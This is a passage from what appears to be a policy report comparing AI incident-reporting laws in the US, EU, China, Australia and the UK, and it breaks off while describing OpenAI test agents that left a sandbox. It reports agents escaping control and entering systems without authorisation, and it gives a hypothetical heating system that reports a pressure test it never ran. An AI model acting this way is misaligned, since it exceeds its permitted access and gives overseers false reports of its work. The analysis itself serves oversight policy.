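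This clause covers only US federal texts, so Brookings is wrong to give the EU AI Act as an example of a standard that California would accept under it.

Even voluntary guidance documents can qualify. A developer that chose to follow a designated guidance document and then failed to meet its standards would violate California law, so the state could make voluntary federal guidance enforceable against the companies that opted for it.

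The federal guidance of October 2026 probably would not qualify as substantially equivalent to California's SB 53, because the two cover different incidents. SB 53 requires reports of the theft of a model's weights when someone dies or is injured as a result. The guidance covers control incidents, which exclude actions caused by an attacker, so it is narrower than SB 53 for thefts and misuse. It is broader for agents that misbehave without causing harm.

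### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with legislators, who amended the act in 2026. Under the agreement Hochul announced at the signing, large AI developers must report incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The duty begins on 1 January 2027. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The version passed in June 2025 set these maximums at $10 million and $30 million, which are the figures Brookings gives.

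Hochul announced that a new oversight office would be part of New York's Department of Financial Services. Matias and Zhang call the office DIGIT and describe its job as monitoring incidents and enforcing the act. Developers in New York will therefore report to an office that may also act against them, which favours holding them accountable over encouraging them to be candid. California splits monitoring and enforcement between the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general.

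New York's deadline is much shorter than California's, though the difference depends partly on when each clock starts. Suppose a frontier model escapes its developer's control in March 2027 and injures a warehouse worker. The developer finds strange entries in its logs on 5 March, and on 12 March its engineers conclude that the model caused the injury. New York's 72 hours would end on 15 March. California's 15 days would end on 20 March if finding the log entries counts as discovering the incident, or on 27 March if discovery requires understanding them. SB 53's reporting section doesn't settle this. If the model were still active and likely to hurt someone else, California's 24-hour rule would also apply.

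Starting the clock when the company "determines" something also gives the company a reason to investigate slowly. In this example, a month-long investigation would delay New York's deadline by more than three weeks. An agency could counter this by setting a time limit for the determination, or by starting the clock when the company reasonably suspects an incident.

### Whether reporting should reach beyond frontier models

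Matias and Zhang, of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, consider the RAISE Act an important step but object to its focus on frontier models. A computing threshold measures how much computation went into training a model, but not how independently an agent built with it acts, where people use the agent or which tools it has. Matias and Zhang would base the reporting duty on those features instead.

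As evidence, they note that hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools were in circulation by early 2026. Half of the downloaded agents were meant for unconstrained environments, and most of those could do things like browse the web or control a computer. Meta's agent system Muse, released in September 2026, quickly reached more than four million users.

Matias and Zhang also want reporting to span the whole supply chain, from a model's developer to the companies that deploy it. They warn that the reported information will be unreliable even when companies comply, because no standards exist for AI incident reports or for the analysis that follows an incident. They also say the act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. To counter this, they propose infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper and strong standards for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest.

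Their argument is convincing about deployers. In the freight agent case, the freight company had the logs and the warehouse firm suffered the damage, but SB 53 requires neither to report. Only the developer must report, and it noticed nothing until a customer called.

The case for dropping the computing threshold is weaker. If every maker of a small agent tool had to report within 72 hours, DIGIT would have to supervise a vast number of people, many of whom could not investigate an incident. A more manageable change would be to keep the threshold for developers and add a reporting duty for deployers that depends only on serious harm. A deployer can usually tell that its agent has cancelled a clinic's insulin, although it usually can't tell how many operations went into training the underlying model.

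### Federal laws that cover part of the problem

Brookings described Congress as deadlocked on comprehensive AI legislation when SB 53 became law in September 2025. The Trump administration had relied on self-regulation and voluntary frameworks. A year later, Merken and Scarcella found that there was still no broad legal requirement to disclose dangerous model behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm. The existing duties came from laws for companies in general. Each of these laws protects a particular group, such as investors or people whose personal data leaks, and applies only when that group's interests are at stake.

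The securities rule has the firmest deadline. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is *material*, meaning important to investors. The disclosure must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the company's finances and operations. Private companies are exempt. The rule concerns incidents that endanger the company's own information systems, so a provider whose agent breaks into someone else's computers may have nothing to disclose. The owner of those computers may have to disclose the break-in if it is a public company.

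Even when the rule applies, it gives safety agencies little useful information. Investors want to know how much money a company may lose, so the company can comply without explaining which safeguard failed. An alarming escape may not be material if it costs a rich company nothing.

All 50 states have breach-notification laws, which require companies to tell individuals, and sometimes regulators, when certain types of personal information have been exposed. The requirements vary by state, and there is no comprehensive federal equivalent, although federal statutes cover some companies in fields such as healthcare and finance. The state laws also cover AI companies. They would apply if an agent copied a hospital's patient records, but not if it shut down the hospital's computers without exposing any records.

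Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. It will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, but only once CISA has issued the final rule. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* on 10 November that the rule was still awaiting White House review. Meanwhile, CISA has added more technical detail to its incident form, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. When the rule takes effect, an electricity company that an AI agent has broken into may have to report the break-in to CISA. The agent's provider will have to report under CIRCIA only if the final rule covers it too.

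The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against a company that conceals known security weaknesses or makes false claims about its safeguards. The Justice Department might use fraud and computer-crime laws against a company that knowingly or recklessly let its AI system commit a crime. Both powers allow punishment after the fact. They may encourage a company to be open, but neither requires it to notify anyone by a certain date.

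These laws put most of the duty to report a cyberattack on the victim, because they were written when attackers were criminals who would not report themselves. When the intruder is an AI agent, the party responsible for it may be a legitimate company with excellent logs, and that company may be the only one that knows how many other victims there are.

The older laws would not have required anyone involved in the freight case to tell a federal agency. The cancelled orders are too small a loss to matter to investors, and the agent exposed no personal data. CIRCIA's rule is not yet in force and may not cover a warehouse.

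### The White House's demand for immediate disclosure

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic told the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, about several incidents in which its models had used government and other systems without authorisation. The task force's leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon. They responded the same day with a statement to all AI companies. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reproduces the statement in full.

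The statement goes further than any US law on AI incidents. It tells companies to immediately disclose incidents involving their models, repair any harm, cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, work with the owners of the affected systems, and add safeguards to prevent the failures from happening again. The task force expected Anthropic in particular to be fully transparent with the public and the affected organisations, and to help any Americans harmed. The leaders added that this process "is not optional" and called it a critical national security obligation.

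News reports differed on what this meant. Curi and colleagues described a mandate but noted that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce it. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) also described a mandate. A week later, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force had made no new rules and had not discussed any at its first official meeting.

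The text of the October statement supports the second reading. It cites no statute or regulation, sets no deadline other than "immediately", and names no penalty. A White House task force can't create a legal duty for private companies just by announcing one. It needs authority from Congress or the Constitution, and an agency that wants to write a general rule must usually publish a proposal and invite comments first. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, did cite a statute. It required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from industry.

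The federal government's own guidance also suggests that the task force did not create a binding duty to report. On 16 October, a week after the demand, three federal agencies published advice that lists notifying the government as one of ten voluntary practices.

The demand does not appear to be legally binding, but a company would be unwise to ignore it. Its signatories include a senior defence official and the head of an agency that can investigate AI companies for deceiving consumers. Both have said they will not tolerate delay, so a provider that hides an incident can expect little goodwill from either.

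A more practical weakness is that the statement doesn't define "incidents involving their models", which could mean anything from a break-in at a power plant to a wrong answer about train times. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of agents may have escaped from test environments over the summer of 2026. If every escape counts, companies would have to send the government many notices. If only serious ones count, each company has to decide what is serious, and the government can't easily tell whether a company that reports few incidents had few or set a high threshold.

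### The Accord and the reporting system that Emil Michael is building

The task force's statement also mentions a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies. This is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI chief executives signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The statement describes prompt reporting as an obligation that companies should "honor", which suggests that the task force considers it part of the Accord. However, the statement doesn't quote any promise about incidents from the Accord, and it addresses all AI companies, including those that never signed.

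Trump has called the Accord "morally binding", according to Stan, and that is probably a fair description. A memorandum of understanding normally records what the parties intend to do, and a court would be unlikely to enforce it as a contract. A promise to report could still have some indirect legal effect. If a company told the public that it reports every serious incident and then concealed one, the FTC might treat the claim as deceptive, but only after someone else had discovered the incident.

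The government has also begun to plan a reporting system. Stan reports that Michael will build it and that it should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and other problems. This list differs from both definitions already in use. A jailbreak by a user would not be a control incident under the federal guidance, because the model is following somebody's instructions, and would seldom be a critical safety incident under California's definition. A system that covered all of these events would be the broadest in the country.

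It does not yet seem to be working. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). That period ends around 12 February 2027. At the same meeting, the task force commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, which will cover three subjects, including "model control and accountability". Michael does not appear to have published a form, a deadline or a definition of a reportable event by early December. In November NIST had still not settled how to divide responsibilities among companies, so who must report may still be undecided at the federal level.

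As a defence official, Michael may be well placed to respond to an attack on national security systems, and companies may trust the Pentagon to keep technical details secret. But the Pentagon is a large potential customer for AI and has no general responsibility for consumers, hospitals or small firms. A reporting system built there could easily put threats to national security ahead of incidents like the cancelled insulin order, unless it passes reports on to civilian agencies.

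### What the federal guidance asks companies to do

The guidance by NIST, NSA and CISA ends with a reporting stage that has three practices: coordinating with affected parties (practice 8), notifying the government (practice 9), and sharing information publicly (practice 10).

In the freight case, each audience would need different information. Under practice 8, the provider would tell the warehouse firm which password the agent had used and which orders it had cancelled. The firm could then disable the password, restore the orders and look for other damage. It would need these facts within hours, but it wouldn't need an analysis of how the provider trained its model. Under practice 9, the provider would tell the government what the agent did and, later, why. An agency could use the cause to warn other providers, which the warehouse firm couldn't do. Under practice 10, a public account would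 let researchers and other companies learn from the event. It might be sensible to publish this account only after the firm had secured its login page, since an earlier description could help an attacker.

Practice 8 fills a gap in SB 53, which requires a report to the state but not to the victim. The practice depends, however, on the provider knowing who the victims are. If an agent uses a stolen password on a dozen servers, its provider may have only the servers' network addresses and not the names of their owners.

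To help the reporting stage work under pressure, earlier parts of the guidance advise companies to set criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near misses in advance, and to include reporting in their drills. But the guidance lists severity scores as an area for future work and notes that some of its practices may apply only to incidents of a certain severity. Until there is a common scale, two companies with the same incident could reasonably disagree about whether to call the government.

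The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though its practices may also apply to deployers. In a press release four days after publication, NSA (2026) strongly encouraged all organisations that use AI to adopt the practices. The release describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts", whereas the guidance also includes events that affect nobody outside the company. A company that read only the press release might conclude that it need not report a harmless escape.

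Johnson calls the document the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing the environments where companies test AI models. It is also the clearest federal account of whom a company should tell about a control incident. Federal law does not require companies to follow any of it.

### Bills in Congress

Several bills would give the federal government stronger powers. Merken and Scarcella describe one that would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Unlike most of SB 53, it would require reports even if nobody had been hurt. It would probably have covered many of the escapes of summer 2026, depending on how it defines dangerous behaviour.

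Senators have also considered a *duty of care*, under which AI companies would have to show that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm. One proposal would let the secretary of commerce ask companies for evidence of their precautions. Companies would have to provide it only when asked, so the proposal would not create an incident-reporting duty. Incident records would still be among the most useful evidence to request, because they show whether the precautions worked.

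The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any of these bills that has not passed by then will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

A federal reporting law could strengthen or weaken the existing state requirements. If it left the state laws in place, California could accept federal reports instead of its own only if the federal standard were at least roughly as strict. If Congress overrode the state laws, that protection would disappear, and a weak federal duty might replace the stronger parts of California's and New York's laws. Brookings notes that the federal government has already tried to penalise states that make their own AI policy. A single federal report would be simpler for companies than several state reports with different deadlines, but the safety benefit would depend on which incidents Congress required them to report.

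### The duties compared

Only the state laws require AI providers to report AI incidents as such by a fixed deadline or face a fine.

| Duty | Recipient | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53: critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | Up to $1 million per violation, for large frontier developers only |
| California, SB 53: imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours after discovery | The same |
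| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The state's new AI oversight office | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Securities rule: material cybersecurity incident at a public company | Investors, through a public filing | 4 business days after determining that it is material | Enforcement by the securities regulator |
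| State breach-notification laws: exposed personal data | The people affected and sometimes regulators | Varies by state | Varies by state |
| CIRCIA: cyber incident at a critical infrastructure operator (final rule pending) | CISA | 72 hours, once the rule is in force | None until the rule is in force |
| Super Intelligence Force's demand | The government, affected parties and the public | "Immediately" | None stated |
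| Federal guidance, practices 8 to 10 | Affected parties, the government and the public | No legal deadline | None, because it is voluntary |

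## Who must report in the European Union and other countries

The EU AI Act requires two groups of companies to report serious incidents. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or controls a water supply, report to a national authority. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. So far only Article 55 has much practical effect, because the EU has postponed most of its rules for high-risk systems.

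The EU AI Act sets deadlines for reporting incidents involving high-risk systems. For general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, Article 55 requires only that providers report "without undue delay", and the Commission's voluntary code of practice gives specific deadlines.

| What the incident led to | High-risk system (Article 73) | General-purpose model (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
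| "Widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as the copying of a model's weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

### High-risk systems: reports to national authorities

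A *market surveillance authority* is the national body that checks whether products on sale are safe and lawful. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to report to the authority of the country where the incident occurred, so the provider must file three reports if an incident occurs in three countries.

The deadlines in the table are maximums. A provider must still report as soon as a causal link is likely or, after a death, suspected. If it needs more time to collect the facts, it may send an incomplete report first and a complete one later.

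The deployer often learns of the harm before the provider does. Article 26 therefore requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to tell the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. A deployer that can't reach the provider must report under Article 73 itself. California's law would not have required the freight company in the earlier example to do anything.

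Article 73 leaves some doubt about when the provider's time to report starts. It counts the days from when "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The deployer's knowledge may matter only when the deployer has to file the report. On a stricter reading, the provider's time starts as soon as the deployer knows, so if a hospital using the system waited 12 days to tell the provider, the provider would have three days left to report.

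After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk, take corrective action and cooperate with the authority. It must tell the authority about any planned change to the system that could affect a later evaluation of the causes before making it. For example, a provider can retrain a faulty model on the first night if it informs the authority first.

The authority has seven days from the notification to take "appropriate measures". These measures come from the EU's general law on product safety, which lets an authority have a dangerous product withdrawn or recalled if nothing else will remove the risk. The authority must also notify the Commission of every serious incident immediately, whether or not it has acted. If the incident breached fundamental-rights obligations, the authority informs the public bodies that protect those rights.

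On paper, Article 73 covers more of the reporting cycle than California's SB 53, which doesn't require an explanation of the cause or give the state a deadline for acting on an individual report. But Article 73 doesn't cover the last step, because it doesn't require an authority or the Commission to tell other providers what went wrong.

### Whether Article 73 applies yet

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 73. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act and delays parts of it. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), obligations for most high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules begin on 2 August 2028.

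The delay in the legal text is narrower than that summary suggests. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, delays Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, but Article 73 is in Chapter IX. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, also shows no change to the article's wording. The Omnibus therefore did not delay Article 73, which has formally applied since August 2026.

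However, the reporting duty has very little to apply to. Article 6, which sets out which systems count as high-risk, is in one of the delayed sections. Until it takes effect, a provider can argue that no system is legally high-risk and that it therefore has nothing to report. Article 26, which includes the deployer's duty to alert the provider, is also delayed.

The Omnibus also exempts many older systems. If a provider put a high-risk system on the market before the new starting date, the Act's rules apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A hospital or a bank could therefore keep using a system from 2026 for years without its provider having to file a report under Article 73.

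The safest assumption is that the duty begins in practice on 2 December 2027. A cautious provider might report a death before then, and an authority would be unlikely to refuse the report, but it would be difficult to punish a provider for not reporting.

### Which reports go to Brussels instead

The Omnibus also changed who receives some of the reports. The AI Office now supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as well as AI systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. Providers of high-risk systems in either group will report serious incidents to the AI Office by the same deadlines. National authorities still supervise AI systems in several fields, including critical infrastructure, policing, border control, most of finance and the courts.

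This lets the same officials compare incidents with a developer's model and incidents with its products. The routing of reports may cause trouble, because the AI Office must pass each report to the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, while under Article 73 the report goes to the country where the incident happened. If a company based in Ireland had an incident in Portugal, the new paragraph would guarantee that the Irish authority is told, but not that the Portuguese authority is.

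Penalties also differ. The Act lists breaches that can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The list includes a deployer's failure to alert the provider but not a provider's failure to report under Article 73, for which member states set their own penalties. The Omnibus lets the AI Office impose fines on the same scale as those for listed breaches for any breach of the Act by a company it supervises. Once the rules apply, a provider that fails to report could therefore be fined 3% of its turnover or a much smaller sum, depending on who built the underlying model.

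### The guidance is still a draft

Article 73 required the Commission to publish guidance on the reporting duty by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September 2025. The European Commission's announcement, *AI Act* (2025), says the draft clarifies definitions, gives practical examples and explains how the duty relates to other laws. Companies could comment until 7 November 2025. Latham & Watkins expected a final version that would apply from 2 August 2026.

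No final version appears to have been published by early December 2026, sixteen months after the legal deadline. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists the guidance as a draft on a page that already gives the Omnibus's new dates. The delay does little harm while Article 73 is mostly dormant, but providers need to settle two questions covered in the draft before they write their procedures: how to judge whether an AI system caused an incident, and when a provider counts as "aware" of one.

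Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* lists the draft's purposes for the reporting duty as early warning for authorities, accountability for providers, timely corrective measures and transparency. The duty therefore aims at both learning and accountability, and Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems in other industries manage to combine the two. The Commission has tried to reduce the conflict between these aims by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* doubts whether this will hold in practice.

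### The most capable models: reports to the AI Office

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, the Act's term for risks that come from the most capable models and could spread across the EU market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models must track and document serious incidents, and report relevant information and possible corrective measures to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

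This duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Omnibus did not delay it. Providers whose models were already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office has been able to enforce the duty only since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

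The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts wrote at the Commission's invitation, sets reporting deadlines of 2, 5, 10 and 15 days. Each period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. This can be weeks later than the starting point in Article 73, because a provider may learn of a death from the news long before anyone connects it to the model.

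The first report covers what happened, who suffered harm, which model was involved and how, what the provider has done or plans to do, and what it thinks the authorities should do. The root-cause analysis can come later. The provider must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The later reports also include any patterns that seem connected to the incident, such as data on near misses, which the Act itself doesn't require providers to report.

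The Code also asks providers to look for incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary (2025), they should monitor news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users, third parties and companies that build on the model a clear way to report incidents. In the freight example, this would have given the warehouse firm a way to report what happened.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A company that doesn't sign is still bound by Article 55, but it has more room to argue over "without undue delay" than over a fixed number of days. If a signatory missed the five-day deadline, that would be strong evidence of undue delay, because the company had accepted five days as reasonable, but it would not automatically be a breach of the Act.

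### One heating failure, reported twice

An invented case shows how the two duties fit together. It is set in January 2028 because Article 73 will hardly apply before then. In December 2027, a Danish software company put a system for running district heating networks on the market. The system is built on an American company's general-purpose model, which has systemic risk as the Act defines it, and the American company has signed the Code. A private heating company in a Finnish town uses the system.

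On the night of Monday 10 January, at −25°C, the system reports a pressure test that it never ran, then closes the valves to half the town. Water freezes in the mains and bursts them, and the heating company will have to rebuild much of the network. On Tuesday morning the heating company traces the commands to the AI system and alerts the software company. An elderly resident dies of cold on Friday 14 January, and the software company learns of the death that day.

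On 25 January the software company's engineers find the cause. During training, the model had learned to report checks as complete without running them. They tell the American company the same day, and it corrects the model. On 31 March all parties agree that the incident is resolved.

| Latest date (2028) | Who acts | What it must do | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 January | Software company | Report the disruption to the Finnish authority | Article 73, 2 days |
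| 20 January | Finnish authority | Take appropriate measures, if the report arrived on 13 January | Article 73, 7 days |
| 24 January | Software company | Report the death | Article 73, 10 days |
| 27 January | American company | Report the disruption to the AI Office | Code, 2 days |
| 4 February | American company | Report the death to the AI Office | Code, 10 days |
| 24 February and 23 March | American company | Send updates | Code, every 4 weeks |
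| 30 May | American company | Send the final report | Code, 60 days after resolution |

The Finnish authority has to act five days before anyone knows the cause. It can have the heating system switched off across Finland, but on 20 January it has no reason to suspect a problem with a hospital system in Spain that uses the same model. The Finnish authority notifies the Commission of the incident soon after 13 January, but the Commission may not learn of the model's role until two weeks later. After that, the AI Office is the only public body in this example that both knows the fault is in the model and supervises the company that can correct it for everyone.

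Most of these reports would not be required if the facts were slightly different. If the heating had come back by morning with no damage and nobody hurt, the disruption would have been neither serious nor irreversible, so there would be no serious incident. If the software company had started selling the system in the summer of 2027 and not changed its design since, Article 73 would not cover it. The American company would still have to report if somebody told it that its model was involved. But the Article 73 investigation revealed the model's involvement, so without that investigation the AI Office might never find out.

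### Data-protection and cybersecurity reports

An AI incident can also trigger older reporting duties, which are already in force and have much shorter deadlines. These duties apply to different companies, which report to different authorities.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that decides how to use personal data must report a breach of that data to the data-protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected. An AI provider that processes data only on a customer's behalf must tell the customer about a breach, and the customer makes any required reports.

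NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, covers organisations that run services in important sectors such as energy, transport and health. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out three reporting steps: an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a notification within 72 hours, and a final report after a month. In the Finnish case, the heating company would probably have to send the national cybersecurity team an early warning by 12 January, a notification by 14 January and a final report by 14 February. The directive covers failures as well as attacks, so the lack of an intruder doesn't matter.

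The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software products, added another reporting duty on 11 September 2026. According to Taylor Wessing, manufacturers must give warning within 24 hours of learning that somebody is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product or that a severe incident has affected its security, and must send a fuller notification within 72 hours. Kennedys' *Comparative overview of reporting requirements under EU data protection and cybersecurity laws* says the final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix becomes available, and the final report on an incident is due a month after the 72-hour notification. A company that sells a downloadable AI assistant could have to make such a report if attackers used a flaw in it to break into customers' computers.

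One event can therefore produce several reports. Suppose an attack on an AI recruitment system exposes job applicants' medical histories. The employer reports a data breach within 72 hours. Once Article 73 applies in practice, the system's provider may have to report a breach of fundamental-rights obligations within 15 days, because the protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU. If the system is a software product, the provider may also have to send a warning within 24 hours under the Cyber Resilience Act.

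Article 73 removes some of this duplication. If the provider of a high-risk system in one of the Act's listed uses already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, the AI Act requires it to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. This could apply to a heating company that developed its own control system, making it both provider and deployer. It would report the burst pipes only to the cybersecurity authorities, which may know little about why a language model invents a pressure test.

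A separate Digital Omnibus would simplify the rules more widely by amending the GDPR and NIS2, but Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that it was still going through the legislative process.

The AI Act could adopt a schedule for sharing findings like the one in NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. Under NIS2, national contact points send ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, an anonymized summary of significant incidents every three months, and ENISA informs member states of its findings every six months. Companies may therefore learn from incidents that others report, at least as general patterns. Article 73 of the AI Act requires national authorities to notify the Commission of individual incidents but sets no schedule for the Commission to report back what it learns.

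### What the AI Office has asked for

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its new powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

By then OpenAI had notified the office of the break-in at Hugging Face. In November the Commission asked both OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent incidents. According to a Commission spokesperson cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

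The question about changed practices goes beyond notification, and no US law on AI incidents requires an agency to ask it. The question about the number of incidents is less encouraging, because the Commission could have counted them itself if every relevant incident had been reported. It may have been checking what it already knew. If not, either the companies had not reported everything they should have, or many of the incidents fell outside the definition of a serious incident.

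In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow the Commission's requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and called for the capacity to verify those claims. This is a fair criticism of the reporting duty in particular, because an agency can't see an incident inside a company's own test environment. If the provider decides the event isn't serious, usually no one else will have examined it.

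### A duty in force in China

China already had a reporting mandate when Wei and Heim surveyed the field. Article 14 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, contains one such duty. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through further training or similar measures, and report to the authorities. If the provider finds someone using the service for illegal activities, it must act against that user, keep records and report the activity to the authorities.

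China's measures base the duty to report on illegality, not on harm or loss of control. A chatbot that produced banned political content would clearly qualify, but an agent that escaped from a test network might not. The measures also exclude systems that a company develops without offering them to the public in China, so they probably would not cover an escape during internal testing. However, Article 14 links reporting to correcting the model, which SB 53 does not.

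### Australia's plan

Australia has proposed a reporting duty but has not yet enacted it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal, a government website with statistics on the public health insurance scheme. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced new obligations for frontier AI developers and a regulator to enforce them. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, describes the plan as the government's response to the incident.

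The government intends to put the rules into legislation called the Australian AI Standards. Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting* lists requirements for rapid incident reporting, independent model evaluations, and security controls during development and deployment. Developers would also have to assess risks and keep the public or the regulator informed about their safety frameworks. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) counts six duties, which would apply to developers of the most advanced models if they want to operate in Australia.

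The Australian government has promised "rapid" reporting, but its announcement did not specify a deadline, which events would count, or what the penalties would be. The timetable is also uncertain. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, expects legislation in early 2027, whereas EconoTimes reported on the day of the announcement that the government had set no date. The headline of Mills's article, which says that Australia "legislates" the obligations, is premature.

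Until Parliament passes a law, Australia relies on general duties. Its Notifiable Data Breaches scheme requires organisations to report breaches of personal information that are likely to cause serious harm. If an AI agent entered a government portal but exposed nobody's personal data, the scheme would not require a report.

The Medicare incident also shows a gap in reporting that no single country can close. The agent belonged to an American company and the portal to the Australian government. California's law would have required a report only if the event had met one of its four narrow descriptions, and the report would have gone to California. A European authority would have had no particular reason to be involved. Australian law could require companies that do business there to report directly, but a country without such a law would have to rely on the company choosing to tell it or on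 the government's own security staff noticing the intruder. According to Uuk, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, warned that such incidents are often international and likely to recur, and is pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

Australia responded to the portal incident unusually quickly. Less than five months after an agent broke into the portal, there was a plan for new rules that would apply to every frontier developer in the country. But one embarrassing event can also distort the rules that follow it. A law drafted in response to a break-in by an agent could easily neglect the other kinds of harm on the EU's list, such as a wrong medical recommendation.

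### The British committee report

The United Kingdom has no general duty to report AI incidents either. A parliamentary committee considered the case for mandatory reporting in *Guardrails for growth: AI safety and security*, published on 18 November 2026. The committee can recommend a law but can't make one, and the government may reject its advice. By convention, the government replies within about two months, which would be by mid-January 2027.

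In the meantime, British law requires companies to report AI incidents only when an older duty applies. For example, rules that Britain kept when it left the EU require a company to report a breach of personal data to the data-protection regulator within 72 hours. If the Finnish heating failure happened in Leeds, the network's operator might have to report the disruption under cybersecurity law, but neither the software company nor the model's developer would have to tell a British agency that an AI system had invented a pressure test.

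## A test of the rules: the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They did this without being told to, and no one was physically hurt. California's law did not require a report. OpenAI did inform the European Commission, but lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such a case.

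### The test and the break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks. In each task, the agent has to exploit a piece of practice software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI (2026) ran the test without the filters that stop its products from helping with cyberattacks, to measure the most its models could do. The agents worked in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment that was meant to keep them off the internet, but they could install software packages through a service that OpenAI hosted.

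The agents ran on two models. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers, played a smaller part.

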